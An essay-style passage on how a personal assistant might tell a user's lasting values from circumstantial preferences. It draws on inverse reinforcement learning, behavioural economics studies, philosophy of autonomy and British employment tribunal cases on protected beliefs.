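In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask what an observer could learn about an agent's rewards by choosing the environments it acts in. They first set aside ambiguities that no experiment can remove. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in scale and starting point. An agent that cares about nothing may also do anything, including what a devout or thrifty person would do. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as mostly harmless. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, where two substantively different reward functions fit everything seen so far.

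They illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square marked x and often crosses a square marked y on the way. The agent may be attracted only to x, or it may also like y and pick routes that pass through it. Its choices in a second maze show that it finds y rewarding. In a third maze, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it prefers x.

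An observer who can set up any environment needs very few experiments to learn an agent's rewards. First the observer pairs off the situations and lets the agent choose within each pair, halving the field each time, to find the best and the worst. Then, for every other situation, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, and those odds give the situation's reward. With 100 situations and an accuracy of 1%, this takes about 20 experiments, because the observer can test many situations at once.

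Nobody can rearrange a user's life like this, and Amin and Singh say that such an experimenter is unrealistic. They therefore also consider an observer with a limited set of environments, who next picks the one whose least informative possible result would rule out the most reward functions. They tested this approach on mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

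This selection rule helps decide which circumstance to vary, which the persistence test could not do. The best choice is the one on which the rival explanations disagree most. For the care worker, that means changing what saved money can do, as the expiring card does, and changing the colour of the shop would be pointless. But somebody has to list the rival explanations first. Amin and Singh fix in advance the situations that can carry a reward. An assistant whose list includes price and taste but not waste will never look for the change that would reveal that she hates waste. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Full-Stack Alignment* about asking people for their preferences. Finding out whether someone values integrity requires asking about particular trade-offs, such as honesty against kindness, and knowing which ones to ask about already takes some grasp of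 what integrity is.

Recent work has not changed the basic finding. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for a single setting, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for much more general sets of situations and actions. Under the second paper's result, the reward for things that never happen could also take any value. If a user has never been offered a better job in a town without a halal butcher, their behaviour gives no evidence of what they would give up for their halal diet.

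*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of settings to observe can matter as much as their number. It compares two small grids that contain the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, while a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. An assistant may likewise learn more from one week in which a user's budget and diet conflicted than from a year in which they agreed.

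Other researchers either make stronger assumptions or try to learn less about the reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the reward functions that fit by assuming that the true one has a simple structure, for example that most rewards are zero. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the learner create different environments for another player and aims for strategic identifiability, a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward function. An assistant could also settle for a weaker goal. To plan this week's meals, it only has to learn whether the user would accept non-halal chicken to save £2, and it can learn the rest of their standard later.

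### When the user may be making a mistake

These results all assume the agent acts sensibly, apart from some random noise. Consider a user who pays for a gym and never goes. They get a new job that gives them two more free hours a day, then move to a flat next door to the gym, but still never go. If they act on their values, they evidently don't care about exercise, and the assistant should suggest cancelling the membership. But they might care a great deal and lack willpower, in which case the assistant should suggest training with a friend.

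Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot settle such questions. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result:

p(R) = behaviour

For any R, some p makes this equation true. The gym user may want to stay at home and be perfectly good at getting what they want, or want to exercise and always do the opposite of what would serve that aim, or want nothing and act by rote. These pairs of R and p all predict the same actions, and they can keep doing so however many new settings we observe, because a planner can specify what the person does in every setting. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one Amin and Singh removed with extra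 mazes.

Preferring the simplest of these stories does not rule out the silly ones, which are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of wants and planner. In one silly pair, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, so the program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds very little length, just two minus signs. A realistic account of a person is long because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine.

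The silly pairs are provably simple in a programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language in which they are not. The paper conjectures that the realistic account is much longer, and supports this by pointing to the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality.

In daily life, people judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which they call normative assumptions, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. An assistant probably needs them too. The assumption that people are not systematically trying to fail rules out the least plausible explanations and is safe for almost everyone. The gym case needs a more specific assumption, such as "people who keep paying for a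 thing usually want it", and sensible people could disagree about that. The user's own explanation would help, but only if we also assume that people report their wishes fairly accurately.

### Prices, tastes and ancillary conditions

Even if we assume that the user acts sensibly, we still have to separate what they want from the conditions they act under. Economists have drawn this line in very different places. Stigler and Becker explain even a growing love of music without any change of taste, so on their view the care worker's thrift cannot be a peculiarity of her standard. If she stops bargain-hunting after the legacy, they would attribute this to her changed income. If she carries on, they would say that years of practice have made her quick at it, so a cheap meal takes her less effort than it would take a beginner.

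Both results fit the theory, so someone who accepts it can never conclude from the persistence test that an attribute is a value. One could try to settle the matter by moving her to a country where she knows neither the shops nor the food. If she hunts for bargains there from the first day, practice seems a poor explanation. A determined follower of Stigler and Becker could still attribute this to some more general skill, so anyone who accepts the theory has answered the assistant's question before running the test.

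The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start from the choices themselves. Standard economics assumes that a person's choice between two things doesn't depend on incidental features of the occasion, such as the order in which a menu lists them. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, call such features ancillary conditions and point out that they often do affect choice. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they propose relying only on the choices that hold up regardless:

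x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available

This is very close to a persistence test for choices. Suppose a user never picks pork when halal chicken is available, whether they are rich or poor, alone or in company, hungry or full. Then chicken P* pork, and the assistant can rely on that in any meal plan. Suppose the same user picks fish over lentils in the week after payday and lentils over fish in the week before. Then P* does not rank either above the other. Bernheim and Rangel describe P* as the most discerning standard that never overrules a person's choice. They accept that it will often fail to rank things, and it ranks fewer as more conditions are counted as ancillary.

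Whether the user's choices between fish and lentils conflict depends on what counts as an ancillary condition. They conflict if the date is ancillary, but not if "fish with £300 in the bank" and "fish with £15 in the bank" are different options, because the user then has two consistent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel note that their framework works however one draws this distinction, so the framework doesn't supply it. Edelman and colleagues' main complaint about such repairs to preference theory is that deciding which conditions are ancillary takes a judgement about what people really care about, and that judgement has to come from outside the record of choices. They give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, whose choices look the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others.

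### What happened to immigrants and East Germans

Economists have nevertheless learned a lot from large changes they did not arrange, such as migration, which changes the economy and institutions a person lives under but not their upbringing. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, Luttmer and Singhal (2011) used a European survey that asked people on a five-point scale how far they favoured redistributing income. They compared immigrants from 32 countries with others living in the same country, accounting for income, education and other personal circumstances. If views depended only on present circumstances, the average view in an immigrant's country of birth should have made no difference.

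Country of birth made a large difference to immigrants' views on redistribution. When average support for redistribution in the country of birth was one point higher, the immigrant's own support was 0.34 points higher, an effect about as large as that of household income. The effect was strong even among people who had lived in their new country for more than 20 years, so it is unlikely that they were merely slow to learn how the place worked. Immigrants from countries that favoured redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that favoured it, so the effect isn't limited to survey answers. Selective migration could distort the comparison, since people who move are not typical of those who stay. Luttmer and Singhal reduce this risk by studying many destinations, which probably attract different kinds of migrant, and by controlling for what each person stands to gain or lose from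 redistribution.

By the persistence test, an assistant should treat such a user's view of redistribution as a value, since it has persisted after the user left the society it came from. But the figure of 0.34 describes averages, and a particular immigrant may have kept all of the old view or none of it. The view is also weaker evidence of a value in newcomers, because Luttmer and Singhal found a larger effect among more recent arrivals in the working-paper version, so some of what a newcomer brings probably fades. Among people born in the new country to an immigrant parent, the effect was still two-thirds as large. These people didn't migrate themselves, so the result shows that a family's culture persisted, not that any one person kept a view through a change.

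German reunification changed people's circumstances without their having to move. East Germans lived under communism until 1990 and then came under West German institutions. *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 and found East Germans more in favour of state provision than West Germans, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was larger among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It was shrinking, and the paper estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

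In *good bye lenin revisited*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar repeated the analysis with a further survey from 2017. The questions concerned who should provide financial security in five areas, including unemployment, sickness and old age. In 1997, East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that this was mainly the state's job. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by about 4 to 6 points. After that it nearly stopped narrowing, except on unemployment, where views kept converging. On sickness, the gap fell only from 11.3 points in 2002 to 9.8 in 2017, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to close.

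Between 1997 and 2002, the gap narrowed because the views of individual East Germans moved closer to those of West Germans. After 2002, it narrowed mostly because younger people replaced older ones. The views of individuals from East and West came no closer on average, although opinion in both groups generally shifted towards the state. An assistant that compared a typical East German user with West Germans from 1997 to 2002 would have seen the difference shrink and might have classified the user's view as context, a leftover of the old system. If it had compared them from 2002 to 2017, it would have seen a lasting difference and classified the view as a value.

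Present circumstances still explain some of the gap. When Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar add the local unemployment rate to their model, the estimated difference for 1997 shrinks by roughly a quarter to a third. Svallfors (2010), however, used a different survey and found fast convergence and no difference among younger people. Becker and colleagues (2020) argue that East and West already differed before Germany was divided, and that the people who fled the East before 1961 were not a random group. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar reply that the effect grows with the number of years a person spent under communism, which earlier differences would not easily explain.

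Nobody knows exactly what persisted, either. Schools in the East taught the virtues of communism, and *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions indoctrination as one possible cause. If a user supports state pensions because school taught them that private insurers always cheat, what persisted is a belief about insurers. Evidence could correct that belief, and it would have counted as a value under the persistence test only because nobody had offered evidence against it.

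### Before and after payday

Payday is a much smaller change, and it has the advantage of recurring. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang randomly assigned low-income US households to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have wanted much the same things on average, so a difference in their choices should come from how much cash they had.

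People surveyed before payday were more inclined than those surveyed after it to take a smaller sum of money soon over a larger sum later. The survey also asked people to choose when to do a tedious task, and the two groups made similar choices. They also didn't differ in how much risk they took or how well they did on cognitive tests. A shortage of cash explains this pattern well, though the money choices alone could have suggested a change in patience. Somebody who must buy food before Friday has a good reason to want £50 today, however patient they are, but no such reason to do a dull task sooner or later.

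An assistant should therefore treat a user's hurry for money in the last days of the month as context. If it stored "prefers immediate rewards" as a value, it might steer the user away from a savings plan that would suit them for the other three weeks. The study reaches this answer by comparing choices that cash affects with choices that it doesn't, and an assistant could use the same method with a user it has known for only a few months. The monthly cycle also allows something close to Elster's check for adaptation, which requires circumstances to change and then change back.

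### How long to wait

These studies cover very different lengths of time. The households before and after payday were days apart, the longest-settled immigrants had been in their new countries for over 20 years, and the last survey of East Germans came 27 years after reunification. The choice of interval can reverse the verdict, as it did for the East German user. It is hard to choose well because the results in the theory of inverse reinforcement learning hold only if the person wants the same things in both settings. That is a reason to look soon after the change, but old habits and out-of-date beliefs still shape what people do then, so there is also a reason to wait.

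How fast behaviour changes is more informative than a single check. If someone drops an attribute within days of getting more money, as people seem to drop their hurry for cash, the lack of money was probably its only cause. A change over many years looks more like a change in what the person wants, and the attribute may well have been a value at the start. The inference is weakest for people who have resigned themselves to their situation, because an assistant that judged only by speed could mistake their long silence for evidence of a value.

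## The endorsement test: would the user endorse being reasoned out of the attribute?

The endorsement test counts an attribute as context only if the user would endorse being reasoned out of it. Someone who avoids bread because of a mistaken belief about gluten would probably be glad to learn the truth, while someone who keeps a religious diet may resent being argued out of it. The persistence test requires a change in the user's circumstances, but this test requires only a change in the user's mind.

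### Three meanings of "would endorse"

A user could endorse being reasoned out of an attribute in at least three ways:

- Welcoming the attempt: the user is glad now for someone to argue against the attribute.
- Approving afterwards: once persuaded, the user is glad that it happened.
- Conceding in advance: the user accepts now that good enough reasons should change their mind, whether or not they want to hear any.

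Suppose Gareth gave up gluten after reading that it damages everybody's gut. He doesn't have coeliac disease, and he misses bread. His sister, a dietitian, has raised the subject at every family meal for a year, and he is sick of it. Ruth gave up meat because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. She runs a debating society and enjoys hearing a good case for eating beef. A good test should classify Gareth's avoidance of gluten as context and Ruth's avoidance of meat as a value.

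| Version of the test | Gareth and gluten | Ruth and meat |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming the attempt | No, so value | Yes, so context |
| Approving afterwards | Yes, so context | Yes, so context |
| Conceding in advance | Yes, so context | Yes, so context |

Judging by whether users would welcome the attempt misclassifies both people, because that depends on temperament and on how often they have had the argument before. Ruth is open to argument partly because she cares whether killing animals is wrong, which gives her a reason to find out whether she is mistaken. Her openness also depends on the occasion, since she may love the debate one evening and still not want it when she asks for a lasagne recipe.

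Approval afterwards is too easy to get, because almost anyone who changes their mind and stays persuaded will be glad of it. Relying on the user's judgement before the reasoning starts avoids this problem but still leaves the other two versions.

If an attribute counts as context whenever the user concedes in advance that good enough reasons should change their mind, the test classifies Gareth correctly but not Ruth. A reasonable person will concede this about nearly anything, so only a dogmatist's attributes would count as values. A man who refused to hear any argument against his theory of gluten would have a value, while Ruth, who has thought hard about animals for years, would not.

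Gareth and Ruth would change their minds for different kinds of reasons. A good clinical study should be enough for Gareth. Nutrition studies wouldn't persuade Ruth, because she would need an argument that killing animals for food isn't wrong. In the two-place model, Gareth has a false belief about his circumstances c, which someone can correct without changing his standard v. To reason Ruth out of her diet, someone would have to change her standard v.

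This suggests a better version of the test, in which we correct the user's factual beliefs, hold v fixed, and see whether the attribute still follows. It works for Gareth and Ruth but fails for a peanut allergy. The allergic user's beliefs about peanuts are already true, so correcting false beliefs would change nothing, and avoiding peanuts would count as a value. We could fix this by also changing the facts, for example by supposing that the allergy had gone away. But if cows turned out to feel nothing, Ruth would presumably eat beef. Her avoidance of beef would then be context, and only something more general, such as not killing creatures that can suffer, would be a value. The more facts we allow to vary, the fewer attributes count as values, as with the circumstances in the persistence test.

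The better version also requires us to know v beforehand, since we have to hold it fixed, but it is still useful in conversation. If an assistant asks Ruth what would change her mind, her answer separates her standard from her beliefs about animals. The assistant can then tell her what biologists know about whether oysters feel anything, which she would want to hear, without trying to talk her out of caring.

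### Desires about desires

The idea that endorsement makes a desire one's own comes mainly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he separates first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. The most important kind is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

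Suppose Ruth still loves the smell of bacon and occasionally orders some late at night. An assistant that learned only from her orders would add bacon to her standard. On Frankfurt's account, she sides with her desire to avoid meat over her appetite for bacon. The assistant should therefore treat the appetite as context to plan around, and perhaps suggest something smoky made with beans.

Frankfurt asks whether a person sides with a desire, which differs from asking whether they would endorse an argument that removed it. Ruth sides with her desire to avoid meat but still likes to hear the case against it. The unwilling addict would be delighted to lose his craving, but no argument will remove it. The question "Do you want to be someone who wants this?" is simpler than any version of the endorsement test and sorts these two people correctly. It does less well with Gareth, who sides with his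 caution about gluten because he believes gluten is harmful.

In "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976), Gerald Dworkin added a condition about how the endorsement came about. He holds that people are autonomous when they identify with their desires, which roughly means regarding them as their own, and when that identification has what he calls procedural independence. Identification lacks procedural independence if manipulation or deception produced it. This condition would help the endorsement test handle some cases where the user approves afterwards, because approval would no longer count if it came from persuasion that works without good reasons.

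Gerald Dworkin later stopped treating identification as the mark of autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. This may be a better account of autonomy, but it is less useful to an assistant because it can't show which of Ruth's attributes are values. She has this capacity for everything she wants, from justice for animals to a window seat.

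All such theories face a regress. If Ruth's appetite for bacon counts as hers only when she endorses it with a second-order desire, she seems to need a third-order desire to endorse the second, and so on. Gary Watson objects in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are simply more desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds to the competing desires. He proposes looking instead at what a person judges to be good.

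Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compares this to checking a sum. Someone who is confident that further checks would give the same result can reasonably stop, even though more checks are always possible. This seems right for Ruth, who has no doubt that she wants to have the desires she has. It is less reassuring for a gay man who wishes he were straight because his family taught him to be ashamed. He may be quite decisive, but his wish to be straight is still the desire that most needs examining.

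### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tried to evaluate desires without appealing to higher-order desires. He proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant available facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, such as when the desire is about to affect a choice. Nobody may use praise, blame, rewards or personal authority to influence the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

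Repetition matters because Brandt thinks desires are partly the product of conditioning. Gareth might accept the clinical evidence and still feel queasy at the sight of a loaf the next day. If he recalls the evidence whenever he passes a bakery, the queasiness should weaken. One correction would not be enough to show whether his aversion depended on the false belief.

Brandt describes other sources of irrational desire besides false beliefs. People adopt attitudes from their parents or culture towards things they have never experienced. They generalise from unusual examples, as when someone dislikes all dogs after one bite. Early deprivation can also make a desire far stronger than it would otherwise be. A user's thrift may come from such deprivation. Someone who often went hungry as a child may fill cupboards with tins long after money has stopped being a worry, and might relax after enough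 vivid reminders that the shops are full and they have enough money.

But the user might not relax. Brandt accepts that some desires form so early and deeply that no amount of information would change them, and by his definition these are rational. The desire to hoard tins would then have the same standing as Ruth's concern for animals. A desire that persists after the user learns the facts may only be hard to remove.

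Vividness can also cause the opposite problem. A week of slaughterhouse footage might put a contented meat-eater off beef, but a week of operating-theatre footage might also put them off surgery they need. David Velleman objected in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that the same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, which can affect our desires differently. An assistant applying Brandt's method would have to choose between the footage and a table of figures, and it could steer the user by that choice without lying.

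Other philosophers tried to explain what is good for a person by imagining someone with full information about every life open to them. David Sobel argues in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that having all this information may be impossible even in principle. Some lives have to be lived to be understood, and part of what it is like to live them is not knowing the alternatives. His example is a member of the Amish, a religious community that largely avoids modern technology. Someone who has also experienced many very different lives can't know at first hand what Amish life is like for a person who has experienced no other. We could make the informed person forget each life before trying the next, but then they couldn't compare all the lives from a single point of view.

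Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), asks why the opinion of a fully informed version of a person should have authority over the actual person's opinion. Acquiring all that information would change someone's character and concerns. If a woman named Ruth had lived as a butcher, a nun and a cattle farmer, she might want things that the real Ruth has no reason to care about.

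Peter Railton had offered a partial answer in "Facts and Values" (1986). He held that what matters is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's limits. The informed Ruth can then advise the actual Ruth without imposing her own new tastes. But she still has to care about the same things as the actual Ruth, and Rosati worries that she might not.

An assistant can avoid much of this problem because it rarely needs full information. To decide whether Gareth's avoidance of gluten is context, it needs to know how he would react to a few facts about digestion, and learning them won't make him a different person. The objections apply fully when a user asks whether to leave a religion or have a child, because the relevant facts then include what it is like to live the other life.

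### Accepting how a desire came about

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman holds that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The person must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be blocking their ability to reflect.

Christman revised the account in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), where the test is non-alienation. The person considers the trait and how they came to have it, over time and in a variety of conditions. If they would then feel estranged from the trait and judge that it has no acceptable place in the story of their life, the trait is not autonomous. Unlike Frankfurt, Christman doesn't require the person to embrace the trait wholeheartedly, only not to repudiate it.

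The endorsement test suits attributes that the user did not choose. A user raised to keep a halal diet can see that they would probably eat differently if they had been born next door. If that thought leaves them content with the diet, they pass. Another user might realise that they became an accountant only because their father mocked every other ambition, and feel sick at the thought. An assistant that learns this should hesitate to list accountancy among the user's values, even after 20 successful years in the job.

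One objection is that upbringing can also shape the reaction. Suppose a woman gave up a career to look after her parents because her family taught her that daughters should. She reviews this history and feels no estrangement, but her family also taught her that good daughters don't resent such things. Christman can reply that her reflection doesn't count if something has impaired it, but then we need to know which kinds of upbringing impair reflection. If every upbringing that teaches approval impairs it, the halal user's contentment doesn't count either, nor does that of anyone brought up to value honesty.

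A narrower standard seems more defensible. Upbringing impairs reflection only when it leaves a person unable to consider the alternative, rather than merely inclined to reject it. An assistant could check whether the woman can explain why another daughter might reasonably have kept her career. If she can, her contentment carries some weight, but it carries much less if she finds the question unintelligible or frightening. An assistant using this standard will still misjudge some people, especially those who can't easily put their reasons into words.

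### Which self has to endorse the change

A user may judge a change of mind to be good before it happens and bad afterward, or the reverse. Krister Bykvist (2010) describes a hard case in "Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?" A person deciding whether to marry knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single.

Ruth faces the opposite problem, because each of her possible selves would recommend her own life. Suppose we could score her attitudes out of 10:

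| | Her score for a life without meat | Her score for a life with meat |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays as she is | 7 | 2 |
| If someone persuades her | 3 | 5 |

The present Ruth would oppose the change and the persuaded Ruth would approve of it. Bykvist concludes that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it counts. Only the 7 and the 5 therefore matter, so the life without meat is better for Ruth, even though the persuaded Ruth would rank it lower. Her approval afterwards doesn't show that the change was good for her.

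The comparison requires a common scale for the feelings of two selves, and nobody knows how to construct one reliably. It also concerns only Ruth's well-being. She thinks that eating meat is wrong, and she would be unlikely to change her mind just because she learned that she would enjoy her life more afterwards. Parfit's argument for giving priority to a person's current ideals fits her case better.

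Software that advises people over many years will meet this problem repeatedly. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls it the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" by holding to the values a user started with, but if it only does this, it will miss real changes of mind. It can instead "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever the user now professes, but if that is all it does, it will go along with every excuse.

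Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to bring the first closer to the second. A user staying with a generous host asks whether to eat the meat dish on the table. The adviser mentions the user's aim of being vegetarian, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations:

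- The adviser's models were wrong.
- The user has really changed.
- The user still holds the value but disowns it, through self-ignorance or because living up to it has become hard.

"I never believed that" suggests a faulty model of the user, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a real change. But a user who is making excuses could say either, so the wording alone can't show which is true. Lang gives the example of a utilitarian who receives advice such as giving away most of their money and decides that utilitarianism is too demanding. That could be a sound objection to the theory or an excuse for keeping the money.

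To help tell these apart, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, a person can't do two otherwise compatible things, such as hiking and going to a concert on the same afternoon. In an intrinsic conflict, two ways of valuing directly oppose each other, as when a struggling vegetarian thinks the pleasure of meat is no reason to eat it but is still tempted by it. Weakness of will occurs only in intrinsic conflicts. Lang recommends that the adviser by default support the outlook the user has endorsed after deliberation, but not always, because the other outlook may be the beginning of a better one. For example, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him instead.

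Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", an ongoing discussion in which both sides must explain themselves. The adviser points out mismatches among what the user has said, hopes for and does, and the user supplies what the adviser can't see. The user has to show that their values have changed, but not that the new values are correct. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more explanation than a small one. If the discussion settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged until it learns more. Refusing to update them doesn't entitle it to veto what the user does.

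This improves on a single question, because the reasons people give over several conversations are harder to produce on the spot than a yes or no. But the proposal is philosophical, and Lang reports no trial with users. It also favours articulate users, who can justify almost any change, over inarticulate ones, who may fail to justify a real one. Lang leaves the case of users with little self-insight to future work.

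Some of the proposed evidence is doubtful too. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity is a sign of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value is a sign of a real change. But someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about working on the sabbath for years after they have stopped believing it is wrong. Lang calls such evidence defeasible, and in this case the guilt would wrongly suggest weakness of will.

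The adviser may also cause the change it is trying to detect. Lang accepts that users may defer to a system that seems to know them well, believe a false claim it makes about them, and change to fit it. *Constructive Alignment* says that even asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. The user also cannot simply choose the rules for recognising a change of mind. Lang points out that an adviser that let its user replace those rules would be using the old rules to approve the replacement. Someone other than the user has to decide what counts as a real change, at least at the start.

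### A belief or an opinion: the test in employment law

Employment tribunals in Britain make a similar distinction. The Equality Act 2010 protects workers from discrimination because of a religious or philosophical belief, so tribunals have to decide which convictions qualify. They use five criteria from *Grainger plc v Nicholson*, an appeal decided in 2009. The person must genuinely hold the belief. It must be a belief rather than an opinion or viewpoint based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. It must reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. Finally, it must deserve respect in a democratic society, be compatible with human dignity and not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

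Holding an opinion rather than a belief resembles conceding in advance, because someone whose view rests on present information should be ready to drop it when the information changes. Cranmer and Sandberg (2020), in *A critique of the decision in Conisbee*, describe how lawyers later cited *McClintock*, an earlier case about a magistrate who objected to adoption by same-sex couples. The magistrate's view was an opinion because he had not ruled out on principle that such an adoption could be in a child's interest. On that reasoning, a more dogmatic magistrate would have had a better claim to hold a belief.

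Nicholson's own conviction fits the criterion awkwardly. His employer said he was made redundant, but he believed he had lost his job because of his beliefs. In his witness statement, reproduced in Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change Can Be A Legally Protected Philosophical Belief* (2021), he claims that people must urgently cut carbon emissions to avoid catastrophe. He would presumably give this up if scientists found that emissions were harmless. Personnel Today's *Environmentalism meets religion and belief criteria* reports that the employer argued a scientific belief should not qualify, but the appeal tribunal held that a belief could qualify even if it was based on science.

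The first judge in the case relied on how Nicholson lived. Nicholson had stopped flying and renovated his home to use less energy. According to Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson*, the judge found that he had settled views and acted on them, and contrasted this with a mere opinion about whether air travel is environmentally desirable. His actions are evidence of commitment, but they don't show whether new information would change his mind. The appeal tribunal decided only that his belief was capable of protection. Casemine's summary of *Grainger Plc & Ors v. Nicholson* explains that a full hearing would still need evidence and cross-examination to establish that he genuinely held it.

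In two later cases, the same judge reached opposite results about people who avoided animal products. Conisbee, a vegetarian waiter, believed that animals "should not be bred, caged or killed for the purposes of food", according to his statement quoted in Ward Hadaway's *Can vegetarianism be held as a philosophical belief?* (2019). The judge accepted that he was sincere but held that vegetarianism was a lifestyle choice. DWF's *Is vegetarianism a protected characteristic* adds that the judge considered his view an "admirable sentiment". A few months later, the Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v The League Against Cruel Sports* (2020) recognised ethical veganism as a protected belief.

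The employer's lawyers argued against Conisbee that vegans all share essentially the same belief, while people become vegetarians for at least six reasons, including health, cost and taste. An assistant should take this point seriously, because "vegetarian" in a user's profile doesn't show whether the diet is context or value. But Conisbee had given his own reason, which was moral, and other vegetarians' reasons have no bearing on it. Cranmer and Sandberg find nothing in the quoted statement to suggest that he was undecided.

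Casamitjana did present much stronger evidence of commitment. He avoided figs because wasp larvae might remain inside them, walked for up to an hour rather than take a bus that might hit insects, and would go hungry before eating an animal product. The employer conceded that ethical veganism could qualify, and nobody cross-examined him. According to the judgment, he also generally didn't drink alcohol but might in future, since this was not a firm ethical belief. He evidently didn't hold his veganism and his abstention from alcohol in the same way, so an assistant would need to record them differently.

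Commitment could justify the different results if the tribunal were asking how much of a person's life a belief governs. 3PB's *Casamitjana v The League Against Cruel Sports*, a note from a set of barristers, defends the outcome roughly on this ground. But commitment can't justify treating Conisbee's view as less of a belief, because both men objected on principle to killing animals for food. Tribunals at this level don't bind one another, so another judge could still protect a vegetarian. The line between belief and opinion is also hard to apply. In *Harron*, as Kingsley Napley reports, a tribunal found that a sincere claimant had failed three criteria, including the one separating belief from opinion, and he won his appeal because it was unclear whether the tribunal had approached them properly.

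The fourth claimant, McClung, had supported Rangers Football Club for about 42 years. *McClung v Doosan Babcock Ltd* (Employment Tribunals (Scotland), 2022) records that he spent most of his income on matches after paying basic bills, and that he considered this as important as churchgoing is to religious people. The judge agreed that his support was genuine but found that it failed the other four criteria. She compared it to supporting a political party and said it had no larger consequences for humanity.

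| Claimant | Conviction | Result | Facts that might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson | People must urgently cut carbon emissions | Capable of protection | Evidence that emissions are harmless |
| Conisbee | It is wrong to kill animals for food | Not protected | Evidence that animals feel nothing |
| Casamitjana | It is wrong to exploit animals | Protected | Evidence that animals feel nothing |
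| McClung | Support for Rangers | Not protected | None that are obvious |

If the criterion about opinions measured dependence on present information, Nicholson would have had the most trouble meeting it and McClung the least. The results make more sense as judgements about which convictions deserve legal protection. Parliament has good reasons not to protect everything people care about, and the official notes to the Equality Act use supporting a football team as an example of what the Act doesn't cover.

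McClung's case also shows a gap in the endorsement test. He got hooked on Rangers when his father took him to a match at about age eight, and he never concluded from evidence that he should support them. An argument that another club plays better football would be irrelevant, and it is hard to say what reasoning him out of his support would involve. An assistant planning his weekend should still treat the match as part of what makes the weekend good.

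## How reliably people answer hypothetical questions about themselves

An assistant that runs the persistence test or the endorsement test usually has to rely on the user's prediction about a situation they have never been in, such as being rich or losing an argument about meat, whereas an employment judge can look at how a claimant has lived. Psychologists have found that many such predictions are wrong, and some of the errors would lead the assistant to count too many attributes as values.

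### Predicting one's own values

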